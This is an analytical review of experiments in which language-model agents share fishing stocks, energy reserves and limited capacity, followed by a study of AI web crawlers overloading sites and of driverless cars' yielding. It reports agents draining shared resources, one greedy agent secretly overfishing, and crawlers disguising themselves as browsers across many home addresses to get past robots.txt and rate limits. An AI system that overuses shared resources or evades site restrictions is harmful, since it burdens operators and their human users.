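The strategies in these experiments were fixed programs, but language models have also managed shared resources, making each decision as the simulation runs. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early example called GovSim. In one of its three scenarios, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining stock doubles, up to that limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, it never recovers. The agents can talk after each catch and see what everyone took, so they are not anonymous.

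The five agents can take at most 50 tons a month, or 10 each, without depleting the stock. If four agents take 10 tons and the fifth takes 12, the stock at the start of each month falls from 100 tons to 96, 88, 72 and then 40. In the fifth month there are too few fish to meet everyone's demand. The shortfall grows because the remaining fish double each month, so each ton missing one month means two missing the next.

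Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, and most exhausted the resource within a month or two. The best, GPT-4o, sustained it for the full 12 months in 53 per cent of runs. The researchers then let four GPT-4o agents settle into a pattern for three months before adding a fifth, told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The table gives averages across the fishery and two equivalent scenarios.

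| Measure | Without newcomer | With greedy newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that lasted 12 months | 53% | 33% |
| Average survival (months) | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Average gain per agent | 66.0 | 34.8 |
| Equality of gains (100 = equal) | 94.4 | 71.7 |
| Decisions that overused the resource | 10.8% | 15.7% |

Each of the three scenarios had five runs, so the fall in survival from eight runs to five could easily be chance. The drop in average gain is harder to dismiss, although an agent that arrives three months late has less time to earn. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch at first but cut back after the others talked to it. Anonymous agents that cannot communicate can't influence a newcomer this way.

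Later studies tested other disruptive agents. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) includes an example in which one greedy agent secretly overfishes while the others cooperate, and the fish stock collapses. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), however, groups of smaller models often survived longer in a rich environment when told to be selfish, because altruistic groups sometimes harvested too little and starved.

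### Draining a shared energy reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), the agents could not talk to each other and all had the same goal. Four copies of one model each ran a household that generated power by day and used it at night. Each could store energy in its own battery, add to a shared reserve, draw from the reserve or switch off some appliances. If the reserve ran short, the household had to buy costly power from the grid. Each agent was told in its prompt to keep its own household running and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's capacity for everyone. The agents were not asked to cooperate or shown what the others had done.

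The reserve held up to 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and refilled fastest when half full. After using its own power, each household needed 2.75 kWh a night, or 11 kWh for all four. The researchers varied how fast the reserve refilled, so that total need ranged from 80 to 120 per cent of the fastest refill rate. They ran each setting ten times, with 24 rounds per run. The table shows how far the reserve fell below the half-full level on average, as a percentage of that level.

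| Model | Need at 80% of refill | 100% | 110% | 120% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 13% | 39% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0% | 0.5% | 24% | 46% |
| Grok-4.3 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 58% |

All three models preserved the reserve while it could meet everyone's needs, then overused it once it could not. In the scarcest setting, 29 of 30 runs ended with the reserve practically empty. The shortfall was 1.8 kWh a night, so the households could have prevented this by each cutting their use by only about half a kWh, and each had 3 kWh of appliances it could switch off.

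The Grok agents appear to have drawn whatever they needed until the reserve was empty. Under the simulation's equations, if every household stores all its surplus and draws the rest of its needs from the reserve, requests average 1.11 times the peak refill rate over the first 12 rounds, and the reserve runs out in round 14. The Grok agents' requests also averaged 1.11 times that rate, and their reserve ran out in round 14.3 on average. GPT agents drew slightly less, and their reserve lasted until about round 20.

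Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that purely self-interested households would preserve the reserve in every setting if they valued service in the next round at 95 per cent of service now. At 90 per cent, they would drain it by 58 per cent in the scarcest setting, as Grok did. Self-interest therefore didn't make the collapse inevitable, at least in a group of four. The models may have been impatient, but they could also have produced this pattern by failing to plan or to understand how the reserve refilled. More reasoning reduced Gemini's overuse from 46 to 10 per cent but made no clear difference to GPT or Grok.

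The experiment shows that a shared resource can collapse without an aggressor, when every agent follows a reasonable instruction and none limits its use to accommodate the others. It cannot show whether an aggressive strategy would spread, because the agents in each run were identical.

### How far written strategies stand in for live agents

When an operator deploys a program that a model wrote, the written strategy is exactly what runs. For an agent that decides each move as it goes, a written strategy is closer to a statement of intent. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's written strategy can differ from its live play. Five models played a threshold game live, in groups of six. Each player started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group raised less than 120, everyone lost their savings with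 a known probability.

When that probability is below one half, the group does best to contribute nothing. Above one half, it should raise exactly 120 units, for example with 20 from each player. Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every level of risk above zero. When asked separately, three of them mostly identified which choice earned more on average and changed their answer with the risk, but their contributions stayed almost the same. A strategy written from those answers would have behaved very differently from the live agent.

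Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in both studies. The selfish threshold strategies it wrote for Willis and colleagues contributed in only 19 per cent of the histories tested. In the live game, Huynh and colleagues told it that only its own payoff mattered, but it contributed about 20 units even when the risk of loss was 10 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two games have different rules and prompts, but it suggests that written strategies can make a model look more selfish, and more responsive to incentives, than it is in live play.

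Live agents also make mistakes that a simple program would avoid. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups of Qwen agents reached the target in 2 per cent of games, although they would have succeeded every time if each agent had repeated its previous move. A convention of contributing exactly enough leaves no margin to cover even one such agent. Adding one Qwen agent to five Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents, which almost always contributed exactly their share, reduced success from every game to 11 out of 30.

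Huynh and colleagues then used results from the live games to simulate payoff-biased imitation. When the whole population was a single group of six, Qwen did best. At 90 per cent risk, groups chosen by this process reached the target in 47 per cent of games, while groups of randomly chosen models reached it in 76 per cent. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, Gemini did best at medium and high risk.

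The payoffs explain the reversal. A Qwen agent that makes five Gemini agents miss the target keeps 22 units but has a 90 per cent chance of losing them, so its expected payoff is 2.2. The Gemini agents have an expected payoff of 2.0 each, so within that group Qwen looks like the better model to copy. In a larger population, agents in all-Gemini groups get 20 each, which favours Gemini.

This is consistent with the simulations by Willis and colleagues, in which larger groups did worse. They increased the number of agents sharing one resource, while Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six and increased the population from which users could copy. Dividing a service into small, separate pools and letting users compare results across them might therefore protect restraint better than one large pool. Neither study tested this design, and in the one live game Huynh and colleagues used, low risk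 still favoured Qwen at both population sizes.

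## Can LLM agents share a fixed capacity without a rule?

Overfishing leaves fewer fish for the next round, but many computing services have the same capacity in every period. Game theorists study this situation through the El Farol problem, which the economist Brian Arthur introduced in 1994 and named after a bar in Santa Fe. *Shedding light on El Farol* describes a version in which 100 customers decide separately whether to go to a bar with 60 seats. Going is worthwhile only if the bar isn't overcrowded.

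A forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong. As *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* explains, if all the customers expect a crowded bar, nobody goes, and if they all expect an empty one, everybody does. Simulated customers with varied forecasting methods do better, and their attendance fluctuates around 60. According to *The Coordination Gap* (2026), when people in experiments choose whether to enter a market with limited room, the number of entrants also settles near capacity, although individual choices remain hard to predict.

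If customers took turns on a rota, each going three weeks in five, the bar would be exactly full every week. Without a rota, customers can independently decide at random whether to go. If each goes with probability 0.6, more than 60 turn up about 46 per cent of the time. Lowering the probability to 0.5 cuts this to about 2 per cent but leaves about eight more seats empty on average.

The second figure depends on the customers choosing independently. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give a formula for what happens otherwise. If *N* agents each go with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' choices, the variance of attendance is:

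*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

With 100 agents, a correlation of 0.1 between any two agents' decisions makes the variance in turnout almost 11 times as large as it would be if they decided independently. If each agent goes half the time, the chance of more than 60 turning up rises from 2 per cent to about a quarter.

### Why identical agents collide

Copies of one language model may have trouble choosing independently. *Failure to Mix* found that models told to randomise with unequal probabilities tend to pick the likelier option every time, so 100 copies told to go to the bar with probability 0.6 would probably all go.

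Showing a model its own past choices makes its choices more balanced but not more random. Foster had Gemma 4 make ten choices in a row between two equally likely options. All 48 sequences contained exactly five of each, mostly because the model alternated. If many copies alternated from the same first choice, they would all go one week and all stay away the next, even though each copy on its own would seem to be taking turns.

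Even if they randomise perfectly, three identical agents with the same information who choose among three servers will pick three different ones at most 22 per cent of the time. This follows from a bound for identical agents that Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theory of Scene*. In one of their tests, two agents had ten steps to collect eight balls, and neither got a ball if both reached for the same one. At a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, the agents never finished. After each collision, they revised their choices in the same way and collided again.

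Calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help, because the labels didn't determine which ball each agent should take. Yuan and colleagues then prompted each agent to work out a division of labour from the scene and take the part that matched its role. Across all their tests of this kind, including those with targets that the agents had to take together, the success rate was 99.6 per cent with this prompt, compared with 71.1 per cent when agents tried to predict each other's moves.

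A simple rule can have the same effect. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) seated five agents around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. An agent needed both adjacent forks to eat, so if each took one and kept it, nobody could eat. When all the agents acted at once, groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash got stuck in 90 per cent of runs and groups of GPT-5.2 in 25 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for agents that moved at random. When the prompt told odd- and even-numbered agents to start with different forks, Gemini groups never got stuck in 20 runs. They also never got stuck in another 20 runs when the prompt told agents to sometimes wait a turn or two.

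GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 all got stuck more often than the random agents, but they ate about 50% more meals per step. A cautious system that never gets stuck may therefore serve fewer users than one that occasionally does.

The newest models may be better at using differences between their prompts to coordinate. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, two copies of a model played games in which both gained if they chose different actions. Several small models did much worse than the equilibrium benchmark, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat it. Two copies that randomised in the same way between two actions would choose the same one at least half the time, so the better models probably used a difference between their prompts, such as which copy was Player 1.

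Agents can also adjust after seeing what happens. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid around a bar that became uncomfortable once 12 were inside. The agents had no set goal but could talk to others nearby. In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above the comfort limit. Agents inside chose to stay put 77 per cent of the time when the bar was comfortable and 42 per cent when it was crowded. Although all 20 used the same model, their positions, memories and conversations gave them different reasons to act.

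### Three or four agents and a limited resource

Mori and Johnson removed the conversation and gave the agents a score to maximise. In 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, three or four agents each chose whether to request one unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. They knew the capacity and the number of agents, and they saw how many agents had requested the resource in recent rounds. An agent won a point if it requested and the resource was not overloaded, or if it held back and the resource was overloaded. Otherwise it lost a point.

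With four agents and two places, larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds and smaller models in 53.8 per cent. The larger models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the smaller ones were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. Mori and Johnson compared these results with agents that request at random with probability *C*/*N*, where *C* is the number of places and *N* the number of agents. Such agents would overload the resource in 31.25 per cent of rounds with four agents and two places, and in 25.9 per cent with three agents and one place. They conclude that the models failed to share the resource safely and that more capable models did worse.

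Requesting at random with probability *C*/*N* is a reasonable safety standard, but an agent trying to maximise its score would not follow it. Suppose three agents share one place and two of them each request with probability 1/3. The third agent wins by requesting if both others hold back, which happens 44 per cent of the time, and by holding back only if both others request, which happens 11 per cent of the time, so it does better to request every time.

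If all three agents request with the same probability *p*, requesting and holding back are equally good only when (1 − *p*)² = *p*², so *p* is one half. At this equilibrium, the resource is overloaded in half of all rounds and each agent wins 25 per cent of the time. If all three follow the safer policy of requesting a third of the time, each wins only 22 per cent of the time.

The scoring explains this odd result. The agents are playing a minority game, in which players choose between two options and those on the less popular side win. With three agents and one place, there is one winner whether one or two agents request it, so a mild overload doesn't reduce the number of winners. On a real service, an overload could harm everyone.

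With four agents and two places, each agent requests about 65 per cent of the time at the corresponding equilibrium, and the resource is overloaded in 56.8 per cent of rounds. The smaller models overloaded it in 53.8 per cent of rounds, which is far more often than they would have under the safety standard, but about as often as self-interested agents playing the equilibrium would. They were told in the prompt that an overload was a bad outcome, but also that they should maximise their own payoff. The larger models' overload rate of 72.5 per cent is harder to explain as equilibrium play.

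It is also doubtful that model size caused the difference. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs differed in the agents' personalities and in how the researchers added randomness, and they give no margins of error for the comparison. Two of their results can't describe the same runs. In larger-model runs with four agents, 19 of the 20 agents belonged to a type that, on average, took part in an overload in only 21 per cent of rounds. But if four agents overload two places in 72.5 per cent of rounds, they must take part in an overload in at least 54 per cent of rounds on average.

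### Too many requests, or requests at the same time?

A better test of the models is whether they could have scored more by acting differently. Mori and Johnson ran groups of three agents, each running on a larger model, that shared one place and had the same personality prompt. The table gives estimates of how often each agent requested, assuming all three requested equally often and independently. It also shows how often an agent would have won by always requesting or always holding back if the other two had not changed their behavior.

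| Personality | Rounds overloaded | Estimated request rate | Wins if it always requests | Wins if it always holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 25% | 33% | 45% | 11% |
| Contrarian | 70% | 64% | 13% | 41% |
| Trend-follower | 81% | 72% | 8% | 52% |
| Optimist | 89% | 79% | 4% | 63% |

On these estimates, none of the groups was at equilibrium. An optimist would have won far more often by holding back, and a risk-averse agent by requesting. The agents saw the results of every round but did not adjust their choices accordingly. Their prompts discouraged this; the optimists, for example, were told to expect an uncrowded bar.

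Mori and Johnson's data for these groups don't support their suggestion that similar reasoning makes agents request in the same rounds. They calculated a measure of diversity that equals 3 when three agents' choices are uncorrelated and 1 when they are identical. The four groups scored between 2.88 and 2.98, while a group that flipped coins scored 2.80. The measure only reflects how choices vary around each agent's average, so it doesn't reflect the similarity between agents that all request nearly every time.

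Similar reasoning can therefore cause overload without synchronised timing, by making every agent request too often. Perfect synchrony would even have reduced overloads among the three optimists, from 89 per cent of rounds to 79, if they had all requested together 79 per cent of the time and held back together otherwise. An operator with this problem would need to lower the agents' request rate, because random delays alone would not reduce demand enough.

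### Seven small models

Johnson (2026) used the same scoring in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, with seven agents and one to six places. The agents ran on six small language models, including GPT-2, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Johnson chose small models to represent devices that must run without a reliable internet connection.

Each model was given a list of recent attendance figures and predicted the next one, without reasoning about the game. A separate program, which knew the capacity, used this prediction to calculate the chance that the resource would not be overloaded. An agent set to follow its model requested the resource with that probability. If the chance was 10 per cent, an agent set to oppose its model requested it 90 per cent of the time. Other agents fell between these two settings.

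Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

1. Agents request at random with probability *C*/*N*.
2. Agents use identical models and learn from results how far to follow them.
3. Agents use different models and always follow them.
4. Agents use different models and learn how far to follow them.
5. Agents do the same as at level 4, but also form groups, which Johnson calls tribes.

When there were places for fewer than about half the agents, level 1 had the fewest overloads. With more places, levels 4 and 5 had the fewest, with almost none. Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to agents determines whether sophistication helps. Forming tribes reduced overload when places were scarce and slightly increased it when they were plentiful.

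Much simpler agents would produce a similar pattern. The table compares level 1 with seven agents that each toss a fair coin, whatever the capacity.

| Places for seven agents | Overload at level 1 | Overload with fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |

Agents that flip fair coins do worse than level 1 agents when there are three places and better when there are four. The crossover is therefore near the point where capacity is half the number of agents, as in Johnson's experiment. With one place, the coin-flipping agents overload the resource in 94 per cent of rounds, close to the 91.5 per cent that Johnson reports for level 5. Johnson also notes that only about three or four agents requested a place at level 5, even when there was room for more. The sophisticated agents may therefore have done better when places were plentiful largely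 because they left some places empty. Level 1 agents, by contrast, are designed so that their average demand matches the number of places.

Johnson also reports that some agents did very well while the system failed. When the resource had only one place, level 5 agents that followed their models won in 84.2 per cent of rounds, although the resource was overloaded in 91.5 per cent. But holding back during an overload counts as a win. Only 8.5 per cent of rounds had no overload, so at least 75.7 of the 84.2 percentage points must have come from holding back, and these agents seldom got to use the resource.

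### Do the types form an equilibrium?

Mori and Johnson sorted 154 agents from their runs into three types by behaviour. Despite their names, the "opportunistic" agents requested more often than the "aggressive" ones.

| Type | Share of agents | Rounds in which it requested | Requests that succeeded | Longest spell without success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 84.5% | 13% | 35 rounds |
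| Aggressive | 27.3% | 58.6% | 62% | 11 rounds |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20.0% | 10% | 74 rounds |

A stable division into heavy and light users is possible in this game. Consider four agents sharing two places, where two always request and one always holds back. The fourth loses if it requests, because that causes an overload, and also loses if it holds back, because only requesters win when the resource is within capacity. However often it requests, neither it nor the other three can gain by changing strategy. The overload rate can therefore be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so a high rate does not by itself show that agents are out of equilibrium. Mori and Johnson also cite a 2008 study by Duncan Whitehead, which showed that simple learners in the El Farol problem should sort themselves into those who always go and those who never do.

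The three types are not evidence that this happened. They combine agents from groups with different sizes, capacities and prompts, so a share such as 48.1 per cent does not describe any one population. The clustering method was set to find three types, and one of its measures, the longest spell without success, depends partly on the run's length. The personality prompts also explain part of the split. About three quarters of the optimists and trend-followers were opportunistic, and 58 per cent of the risk-averse agents were conservative.

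Johnson's tribes are even weaker evidence, because agents received instructions from a separate program on when to leave a group and which one to join. The agents also started with dispositions spread evenly between following and opposing their models. Johnson leaves open whether agents would form such groups without this program.

Takata and colleagues come closer to showing roles that arise from interaction. All their agents started with the same instructions and no memories, yet some stayed outside until the end of a run, and one repeatedly left the crowded bar to make room for others. But the agents had no payoffs, so we can't tell whether any of them would have gained by changing places.

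The types that Mori and Johnson found therefore group agents by behaviour and do not show that a mixed population is an equilibrium. The mix would also be unlikely to last if users copied the agents that got the most from the resource. On the averages in the table, aggressive agents used it in roughly 37 per cent of rounds, opportunistic agents in 11 per cent and conservative agents in 2 per cent. If these differences held within a single population, users would have good reason to switch to aggressive agents.

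## What have deployed crawlers and driverless cars shown?

Web crawlers and driverless cars already encounter conventions of restraint outside the laboratory. Crawlers download web pages in bulk, often to train or inform AI models, and websites use files to state what crawlers may fetch. Driverless cars share streets with people who expect certain vehicles to give way. Almost nobody enforces the rules for crawlers. Police and safety regulators enforce some of the rules for cars, but leave much of everyday yielding to the people involved.

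### The rules for crawlers

Since 1994, websites have used a text file called robots.txt to set rules for crawlers. Under the current standard, *RFC 9309* by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, the file lists which pages each named crawler may fetch. The standard says crawlers are "requested to honor" these rules, which do not control access. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), a law paper, adds that ignoring the file is not clearly illegal.

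Many sites also state a crawl delay, the minimum time between one crawler's requests. The standard doesn't define this rule, so a crawler can ignore the delay and still comply with the standard. The standard's closest equivalent to backoff is a rule that a crawler must treat the whole site as off limits if a server error makes robots.txt unreachable.

Obeying a crawl delay can make a crawl take much longer. With a delay of 30 seconds, a crawler fetches 2,880 pages a day and needs 347 days to fetch a site with a million pages. At 100 requests a second, it would finish in under three hours.

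### How many crawlers obey

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, changed the robots.txt file on a busy university website every two weeks. They started with a permissive version, then asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between requests, then asked most crawlers to stay within one section of the site, and finally asked most of them to stay off the site completely. The table shows each crawler's compliance rate. For the delay, this is the percentage of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the other two rules, it is the percentage of requests that went to permitted pages.

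| Crawler | Operator promises to obey | 30-second delay | One section only | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | Yes | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Yes | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| Applebot | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |

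Average compliance across all categories of crawler was 62 per cent for the 30-second delay, 31 per cent for the partial limit and 26 per cent for the ban. Kim and colleagues conclude that crawlers are less likely to obey stricter rules. The figure for the delay overstates deliberate compliance, because a crawler that visits rarely will leave 30 seconds between requests without ever reading robots.txt.

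The two OpenAI crawlers mostly ignored the partial limit and then fully obeyed the total ban, which would be odd if they were breaking the rules deliberately. They may have parsed the partial rule incorrectly or loaded it late. The standard says crawlers should not rely on a saved copy of robots.txt for more than 24 hours, but fewer than 40 per cent of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file again within a week. In the total-ban experiment, 15 of 47 crawlers never fetched it.

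Low scores may also come from impostors, because any program can call itself Applebot. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), which reports an earlier test, found that Applebot, GPTBot, ClaudeBot and four other well-known crawlers obeyed robots.txt, while Bytespider read the file and ignored it. Of the 23 third-party crawlers in the study, 20 never fetched the file.

AI systems may use a site's content even when crawlers obey its rules. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites that showed each visiting crawler different invented details, then asked 18 chatbots about the sites to see which crawler had supplied each answer. Chatbots often repeated details that the sites had shown only to search engines' crawlers, and many fetched pages while posing as ordinary browsers. Barring AI crawlers made little difference once a search engine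 had indexed a page.

Most AI companies say their crawlers respect robots.txt, so disputes are often about what counts as a crawler. In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of using a disguised crawler to fetch pages from test sites that had barred its crawlers. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had attributed another company's traffic to it. It also said that its assistant isn't crawling when it fetches a page to answer a user's question, because it is acting for that user. By that reasoning robots.txt doesn't apply, although the server does the same work for each page.

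### What overload does to a site

*How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, April 2025) reported that the bandwidth used to download Wikimedia's images and video had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, largely because of crawlers. Bots made about 35 per cent of page views but at least 65 per cent of the traffic that was most expensive to serve. On those figures, a bot's page view generated about 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as a person's. This is because crawlers also fetch obscure pages, which have to come from a central data centre, while popular pages are cached close to readers.

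The extra load from crawlers leaves less room for human visitors. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a long debate video on Wikimedia, and network traffic doubled. Some connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly. Mueller and colleagues say Wikimedia should have handled the surge easily, but crawlers had already raised the everyday load.

Smaller sites are less able to absorb crawler traffic. SourceHut (2025), a company that hosts software projects, recorded two weeks of disruption from January 23, 2025. Its founder, DeVault (2025), wrote in *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* that he was spending between a fifth and all of his working time each week on crawlers, and that the site still had dozens of brief outages a week. An administrator of Linux kernel infrastructure who posts as Ryabitsev-Prime said DeVault was not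 making it up. The GnuPG encryption project had blocked large ranges of networks from its development site by January 2026, according to a message quoted by Walton (2026) in *Can't reach dev.gnupg.org*.

These accounts come from people who have to deal with the traffic and who usually infer from its pattern that it is for AI training. DeVault does not name the companies responsible.

### Carelessness and disguise

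Some of the overload looks like poor engineering. Google's mirror for the Go programming language, for example, was not an AI crawler and did not hide its identity. DeVault complains that it copied whole projects from SourceHut all day, every day, when it could have kept track of what it already had.

Sites may also fail to offer crawlers a less burdensome way to get their data. A Wikipedia editor commenting on the article by Mueller and colleagues pointed out that Wikimedia had published no bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so anyone who wanted them all had to request them one by one. Mueller replied that crawlers also took material that was available in bulk, and that companies probably preferred one tool that works on every site. Companies could do this out of laziness, without any ill will towards Wikimedia, and a bulk download would remove only part of the load.

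Disguise is much harder to explain as a mistake. DeVault describes requests from tens of thousands of addresses, mostly home internet connections, with randomly chosen browser names and no more than one request from each address in any period he measured. Kim and colleagues' measure compares requests from the same address and counts a lone request as compliant, so by that measure every address in such a group would have obeyed the crawl delay perfectly. Somebody had to arrange all those addresses, and the obvious reason is to get past per-address limits.

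### How operators answered

In March 2025, SourceHut blocked several cloud providers, including Google and Microsoft, and sent some crawler traffic into a trap. It then installed Anubis, a program that makes a visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before it sees the page. After another week of disruption, SourceHut called the solution "robust and reliable" and considered the matter closed (SourceHut, 2025).

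Crawlers got past SourceHut's usual defences in December, according to its *git.sr.ht disrupted by LLM crawler botnets* (2025). They got past them again on June 6, 2026, and SourceHut had to disable many of its web pages for ordinary users as well (SourceHut, 2026). It was still reporting outages in late August (SourceHut, 2026).

SourceHut had switched from Anubis to another program by August 2025, as Andy (2025) notes in *Anubis for Debian Server?*, so the later breaches there do not show that crawlers had beaten Anubis. He also points to a news report that crawlers at Codeberg, another code host, had learned to solve Anubis puzzles. Brucker (2025) found in *More attacks by dump AI-bots* that Anubis lowered the load a lot, but expected the same arms race because the puzzles take little computation to solve.

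To solve the puzzle, the browser tries numbers until one produces a code that starts with enough zeros. Each extra zero multiplies the average work by 16, so a site can't raise the difficulty far without driving people away. The Linux administrator quoted above, posting as monsieuricon, found that at difficulty 6 only extremely patient people could use the site.

Wikimedia has tried to reward clients that identify themselves. In March 2026, about a third of the requests to its APIs came from clients that didn't, and Tweed (2026), in *New global API rate limits*, announced low limits for these clients and higher ones for those that did. Many defences instead penalise crawlers that give their real names, because these are the easiest to block. heise online's *Wikipedia* reports that large numbers of bots built to look like human visitors had reached Wikipedia in May and June 2025.

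Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites Cloudflare's data on how many pages each company's crawler fetched for every visitor the company sent back. The figure was about 14 for Google's search crawler, 1,700 for OpenAI's and 73,000 for Anthropic's. Publishers used to gain readers in return for the cost of being crawled, but on these figures that exchange has largely ended. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells products that address the problem.

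One remedy is for sites to ask crawlers to pay for each page. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026) argues that publishers need this income now that AI systems use their work without sending readers. But it estimates what crawlers would pay from visits they made when crawling was free, at an assumed 0.4 cents a visit, so the estimates can't show whether crawlers would pay, leave or disguise themselves. Licences have also changed which crawlers sites allow. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that *The Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and several other newspapers allowed OpenAI's crawlers while barring others.

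So the countermeasures changed at least the crawlers' tactics, and some gave sites months of relief. Wikimedia still described the load as unsustainable in March 2026.

### Why rival crawlers have little reason to stop

In the Hawk-Dove game, aggression stops spreading because aggressors increasingly injure each other. Crawlers that overload a site also interfere with each other, but most of the harm falls on the site and its readers.

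Suppose an aggressive crawler sends *a* requests a day and a restrained one sends *r*, and the site manages to answer a share *s* of all requests. Each answered request is worth 1 to the crawler, and each attempt costs it *f*, whether or not it succeeds. The aggressor's advantage is:

(*a* − *r*)(*s* − *f*)

As more crawlers become aggressive, *s* falls for everyone. Crawlers keep gaining from aggression until *s* drops to *f*, where a stable mix is possible. If an attempt costs 1 per cent of what a page is worth, that happens only when 99 per cent of requests fail, so the site would be almost unusable by the time the crawlers reached any equilibrium.

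A proof-of-work puzzle raises *f* only slightly. If each page took a second of computing and an hour of computing cost 5 cents, a million pages would cost about $14. At the assumed 0.4 cents a page, they would be worth $4,000, so the puzzle would add about 0.35 per cent of a page's value to the cost of an attempt. To hold failures at 10 per cent, an attempt would have to cost 90 per cent of the page's value. A price per page could come much closer to that if the crawler could not avoid paying by pretending to be a person.

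Crawler operators share a long-term interest in restraint. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) treats the pages that remain open to crawlers as a common-pool resource, like the forest in the earlier group games. This resource is already shrinking. According to *terms.txt* (2026), robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the text in the training collections it studied in April 2023. A year later, they covered more than 5 per cent of that text, and over a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. But an operator that holds back bears all the losses from doing so, while its rivals share the benefit. It may even do worse than they do when sites close, because it obeys the new restrictions.

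### The car that always stops

With driverless cars, the AI may be the restrained party, and people may exploit it. In a 2018 paper, *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Adam Millard-Ball treats a crossing as a game of Chicken between a pedestrian and a driver. Each wants to go first, but they crash if neither yields. In his model, pedestrians usually hold back because a human driver might be distracted, drunk or reckless. They know that a driverless car will be cautious, so they can step out in front of it with impunity.

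Suppose going first is worth 1 to a pedestrian and being hit is worth -10,000. The pedestrian should step out only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below about 1 in 10,000. If one human driver in a hundred wouldn't stop and pedestrians can't tell which, they should wait for all of them. The other 99 drivers then get to go first because of the one who wouldn't stop. A driverless car with sensors on its roof doesn't get this benefit, because pedestrians can recognise it and know it will stop.

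Millard-Ball's model suggests that such cars could be slow in busy streets, which might put people off using them, and that city neighbourhoods could come to favour pedestrians. Whether that is a bad outcome depends on how passengers' time is weighed against pedestrians' time. Where the law already gives pedestrians priority at a marked crossing, a pedestrian who steps out is following the convention, and the human drivers who did not yield had been ignoring it without penalty.

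The model is theoretical and leaves out some things that deter people. Pedestrians may distrust the car's sensors, fear the human driver behind it, or be polite.

### Making the cars more assertive

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has moved away from the very cautious car in the model. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in late 2025 that Waymo's cars had begun to drive more like impatient human drivers. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive" and that this was necessary to expand in San Francisco's busy streets. An overcautious car can hold up traffic, so some of this assertiveness may help other road users as well as passengers.

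It is unclear how much the change alters the game with pedestrians. A car that edges forward but always brakes for a person resembles the Bully in the animal simulations, which attacks but backs down when the opponent fights back. Pedestrians who learn that the car will brake can still step out. To deter them, a car would have to actually be less likely to stop, and no operator could defend that. At the end of 2024, Geoffrey Fowler of *The Washington Post* reported that Waymo cars often failed to stop for him at a marked crossing in San Francisco. His test was informal and covered one place, but a study of yielding would need to make the same kind of observation systematically.

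Other violations look more like faults. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin reported a series of similar cases, some after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. In December Waymo issued a recall, correcting the software in about 3,000 cars. No public evidence shows that Waymo chose to pass school buses to save time. Making cars more assertive could still increase the risk of such errors, and outsiders can't easily check whether it does.

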